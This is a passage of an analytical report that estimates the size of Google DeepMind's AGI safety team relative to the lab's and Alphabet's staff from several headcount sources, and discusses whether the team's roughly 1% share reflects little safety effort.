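If "nearly 200" means 190 to 200 and "some 5%" means 4.5% to 5.5%, the total could be from about 3,500 to 4,400. It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to the headcount in May or in August. This is still the best total to compare with Shah's range, which dates from the same month.

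The lab was much larger by March 2025, when The Information published an organization chart that put the staff under Hassabis at around 5,600, up from 2,500 two years earlier. An edition of the chart dated September 2025 repeats both numbers and the phrase "two years ago", so the 5,600 was probably not a new count and is best dated to March.

The date of the 2,500 figure is less clear. It could describe either the old DeepMind or the merged lab, because DeepMind and Google Brain were still separate two years before the March edition but had merged by two years before the September edition. If the March edition is right, steady growth from 2,500 to 5,600 would put the lab at about 4,400 people in August 2024, at the top of the range derived from TIME's report.

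Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, gives much lower estimates in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026). It puts the staff at 1,917 in 2023, 2,517 in the third quarter of 2024 and 4,013 in March 2026. The 2024 estimate looks too low, because it is almost the same as The Information's total for 2023, and the lab had taken in more of Google's researchers since then. One possible reason is that former Google Brain staff still listed Google as their employer in their online profiles.

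The highest and least reliable total comes from *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), a post on a personal blog. It puts the lab's staff at 7,600 and its parent company's at 180,000 in March 2026.

| Date | Staff of Google DeepMind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,917 | Revelio Labs |
| March or September 2023 | 2,500 | The Information |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,517 | Revelio Labs |
| August 2024 | about 4,000 | Calculated from TIME |
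| March 2025 | 5,600 | The Information |
| March 2026 | 4,013 | Revelio Labs |
| March 2026 | 7,600 | *Google DeepMind After the Merger* |

A growth rate for the lab, like one for the safety team, needs two totals from the same source. The Information's 2,500 and Revelio Labs' 4,013 imply growth of 61% in about three years, but replacing the second figure with the blog's 7,600 raises the growth to 204%.

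### ASAT's share in August 2024

The lowest possible share is the smallest team size divided by the largest staff total for that date, and the highest is the largest team size divided by the smallest total. The table also includes Alphabet, with an assumed workforce of 150,000 to 200,000. That range is deliberately wide because ASAT's share of Alphabet is tiny at either end.

| Step | Lowest share | Highest share |
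|---|---|---|
| People in ASAT | 30 | 50 |
| Staff of Google DeepMind | 4,000 | 2,517 |
| Division | 30 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0075 | 50 ÷ 2,517 ≈ 0.0199 |
| **Share of Google DeepMind** | **0.75%** | **about 2.0%** |
| Staff of Alphabet (assumed) | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Division | 30 ÷ 200,000 = 0.00015 | 50 ÷ 150,000 ≈ 0.00033 |
| **Share of Alphabet** | **0.015%** | **about 0.033%** |

Between 1 in 133 and 1 in 50 of the lab's staff were therefore in ASAT. Uncertainty about the size of the lab affects this range almost as much as uncertainty about who belongs to the team. The higher staff total is 1.6 times the lower one, and the wide definition of the team includes 1.7 times as many people as the narrow one.

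The upper part of the range is doubtful because it depends on Revelio's low estimate. Using a staff total of 4,000 for both ends gives a share of 0.75% to 1.25%, so "about 1%" is a fair summary. If the lab already had 4,400 people, the lowest share would be 0.68%.

ASAT's share of the lab's staff had probably risen since early 2023. If the lab grew from 2,500 people to 4,000, it grew by 60%, while ASAT's published growth rates imply that the team grew by about 90% from the start of 2023. This assumes that the 2,500 figure is for the lab before the merger. The two totals for the lab also come from different outlets, but ASAT would have grown faster even if the lab had reached 4,400 people.

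For some purposes, it would be fairer to compare ASAT with the lab's research staff, because ASAT consists mainly of researchers and engineers, while the lab also employs lawyers, recruiters and product managers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, that counts only research and advanced-engineering staff, excluding managers, executives, interns, customer-facing roles and non-technical staff. Zeki tracked 20,900 such people at ten companies in August 2026, but Nolan doesn't give the number at Google DeepMind.

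Google DeepMind's research and engineering headcount had grown by about 27% a year since 2022. ASAT grew faster, by 39% in 2023, so its share of the lab's research staff may have risen by about 9% that year, for example from 2.0% to 2.2%. But the 27% is an average over several years, and the lab's growth in 2023 may have been quite different.

### How the denominator moved

The lab's total staff grew from 2,500 to 5,600 in two years, or about 50% a year, nearly twice Zeki's 27% for research staff. The periods and methods differ, but product teams probably account for part of the gap. The Information notes that the lab had added several Google teams in those two years, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot. A chatbot team needs designers, product managers and ordinary software engineers, most of whom would fall outside Zeki's categories.

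The April 2023 merger brought the Brain team into the lab. Google Research's model-building teams and the Responsible AI teams followed in April 2024, and the Gemini chatbot team had joined by March 2025. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the new leadership in August 2026, the lab also had teams that served outside developers. There are no published figures for how many people moved in any of these transfers.

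A combined total for Google DeepMind and Google Research would avoid some of these problems, because a researcher who moved from one to the other would stay in the denominator. No such total seems to be public. It would still have lost the computational photography and on-device intelligence teams, which Pichai moved from Google Research to a new platforms and devices division in the same reorganization of April 2024.

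Suppose a lab has 4,000 people, including a safety team of 40, and belongs to a company of 100,000. The company then moves a product team of 1,000 people into the lab.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 40 | 40 |
| Lab | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety team's share of the lab | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Company | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Safety team's share of the company | 0.04% | 0.04% |

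The safety team's share of the lab's staff falls by a fifth, although the team has lost nobody and the company employs the same people as before. The team would need ten more members to get back to 1.0%. Whether it needs them depends on what the new colleagues do. Designing the chatbot's menus may create no extra work for the safety researchers, but giving the model access to people's email and bank accounts may create much more.

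Google DeepMind's responsibility team was due to leave the lab in September 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the transfer as part of a broader integration of the lab with the rest of Google, so other functions may follow. The move would have little effect on the remaining teams' shares of the staff. Removing 90 people would raise each share by about 1% in a lab of 7,600, or about 2% in a lab of 4,013, so a team with 1.00% of the staff would then have 1.01% or 1.02%.

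### Shares for 2026

The responsibility team is the only safety group with a published size for 2026. Its share of the lab before the transfer depends heavily on which total is right:

90 ÷ 7,600 ≈ 1.2% and 90 ÷ 4,013 ≈ 2.2%

Both totals are from March, about six months before the team was due to move. If the lab kept growing over the summer, the true shares were slightly lower. After the move, the team would make up none of Google DeepMind's staff but still about 0.05% of Alphabet's, based on the blog's figure of 180,000.

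No current figure is available for ASAT. It is easy to fill the gap by dividing the old range by the new total:

30 ÷ 7,600 ≈ 0.4% and 50 ÷ 7,600 ≈ 0.7%

This calculation assumes that ASAT stayed the same size for a year and a half while the lab nearly doubled. That assumption alone makes ASAT's share appear to have fallen by almost half from the 0.75% to 1.25% for August 2024.

A safer approach is to estimate how large ASAT would have had to become to keep its share of the lab's staff. Revelio's estimates probably miss many people, but they at least come from one source, and they show the lab growing by 59% between the third quarter of 2024 and March 2026. At that rate, ASAT would have needed 48 to 80 people. If the lab instead grew from 4,000 to the blog's 7,600, ASAT would have needed 57 to 95.

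That much growth is possible but not very likely, because the February 2025 hiring round was small and Shah said in December 2025 that the lab was hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI. ASAT's share of the lab has therefore probably fallen since 2024, after rising over the previous year and a half. A large transfer of staff into the team, or a lot of private recruitment, would change that conclusion.

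Departures are another reason for caution about growth. According to Nolan, the lab hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a team has to hire twenty people to grow by ten. Zeki's figures cover the whole lab, and nobody has published the ratio for ASAT.

### Capability research and safety research

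Some people ask about ASAT's share because they want to know how the lab divides its effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. Someone seems to have asked this in the discussion under Rohin Shah's February 2025 hiring notice. The person who replied said that capability research was the larger of the two, but that they didn't know the ratio and had no easy way to get it.

Shah probably wrote it, since he was answering applicants' questions in the same discussion. If he did, one of the four people then leading ASAT could not easily find out how the team's size compared with the research around it. The ratio is hard to calculate because somebody would have to sort the whole lab's work into two kinds, and many projects would fit both. A researcher who improves a model's ability to follow instructions, for example, might describe the work as either capability research or alignment.

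The ratio could also refer to people, money or computing power, and these may give very different answers. Training a large model takes far more computing power than most safety experiments, even if the two projects have the same number of researchers.

If Google DeepMind had 4,000 employees in August 2024, it had between 79 and 132 other employees for every member of ASAT. The ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers can't be calculated from these totals, because the other employees included Gemini Safety, the responsibility staff, biologists, weather forecasters and all administrative staff.

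### Whether a small share means little effort

The numbers are a reasonable basis for concern. Google DeepMind wants to build AGI, and its leaders accept that AGI could do severe harm, but the main team working on technical ways to prevent that harm made up about 1% of the lab's staff when its size was last published. The team has complained that it is short of people. In the notice, Shah also conceded that, to at least some degree, not everyone with a say in decisions at Google took AGI safety seriously and that it was constantly at risk of being pushed aside by more urgent matters. He was unsure how much these problems mattered.

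The lab's priorities have probably increased this pressure. Current and former employees told Nolan that the lab had become more tightly organized around improving and selling Gemini, and some researchers felt this was displacing open-ended, long-term science. Much of ASAT's research is meant for systems more advanced than today's, so the same change could harm it, although the team has responded partly by working more closely with Gemini.

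The teams' share of staff is a poor measure of their influence. Shah argued that ASAT, though small next to Google, was responsible for an approach to AGI safety that applied across the company through the Frontier Safety Framework. A larger company does not need more people to write such a framework. Getting it published also took a lot of consultation with people elsewhere at Google, whose time is not counted in ASAT's headcount. Shah took their cooperation as evidence that they cared about the subject.

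The team also gets a lot of help that a small independent organization would have to provide for itself. Google has specialists for every layer of its computing systems, down to the chips, so a safety researcher with a technical problem can usually find a team that knows how to solve it. ASAT has a small engineering group for research tools, but it doesn't have to build data centers or train a frontier model from scratch. This support lets thirty people run experiments that a group of the same size couldn't run without it.

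Shah was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team. The comparison is rough, because he had only skimmed the charity's list of grants and left out its funding for AI governance. But if the two amounts are close, the team may be a large part of a small field, even though it is only about 1% of Google DeepMind's staff.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether safety work has to grow along with capability research. Some of it clearly does, because each new frontier model needs new tests and each new product built on it can create new ways to misuse it. A lab that doubles the number of models it produces without adding testers will have to test each one less thoroughly or find testers elsewhere. Other safety work depends much less on the lab's size. If researchers find a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its intentions,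 they can probably use it on ten models almost as easily as on five.

The argument that other teams help is convincing for Frontier Safety, where partner teams test models for dangerous capabilities and security engineers protect them from theft. ASAT's share of the lab greatly understates how many people do that work. The argument is much less convincing for research on how to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Gemini Safety and the security teams work mainly on current models, and there is little evidence that many people outside ASAT work on this problem. The figure of about 1% may be close to the share of the lab doing this kind of alignment research, or even too high, since the 30 to 50 people also included Frontier Safety.

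Google could test the claim that the team is too small by listing the experiments, tests and safeguards that ASAT considered important but postponed for lack of staff. A long list would support the claim, especially if some items concerned models that Google had already released. Records showing that assessments regularly finished late, or that testers dropped planned tests to meet a launch date, would also support it. If the list were short and new recruits mostly worked on minor projects, the team's small share of staff would matter much less.

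The claim about influence needs evidence from Google's decisions, ideally cases in which the Framework led it to delay a model, withhold a feature, or add a safeguard that lost it money or users. A framework that applies to every frontier model but never changes what the company does would add little to the team's influence. Such changes may have happened without becoming public, because companies rarely announce the products they decide not to release.

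The best evidence of how much other teams help would be the time they spend on it, with a separate figure for work that Google would have done anyway, such as protecting Gemini from theft. Time spent on extra tests for sabotage, or on monitors that slow down Google's own AI agents, is better evidence of commitment because it is hard to explain on ordinary commercial grounds.

Outsiders could check part of this with existing methods. Zeki sorted the people who joined and left the lab over twelve months by expertise, and found that specialists in large language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of those who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. The lab was gaining expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science. Nolan's article has no such figures for alignment or safety. The same analysis of those fields would show whether the lab was gaining or losing safety specialists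 relative to other staff, though it would miss people with no public profile and researchers who took up safety work after they were hired.
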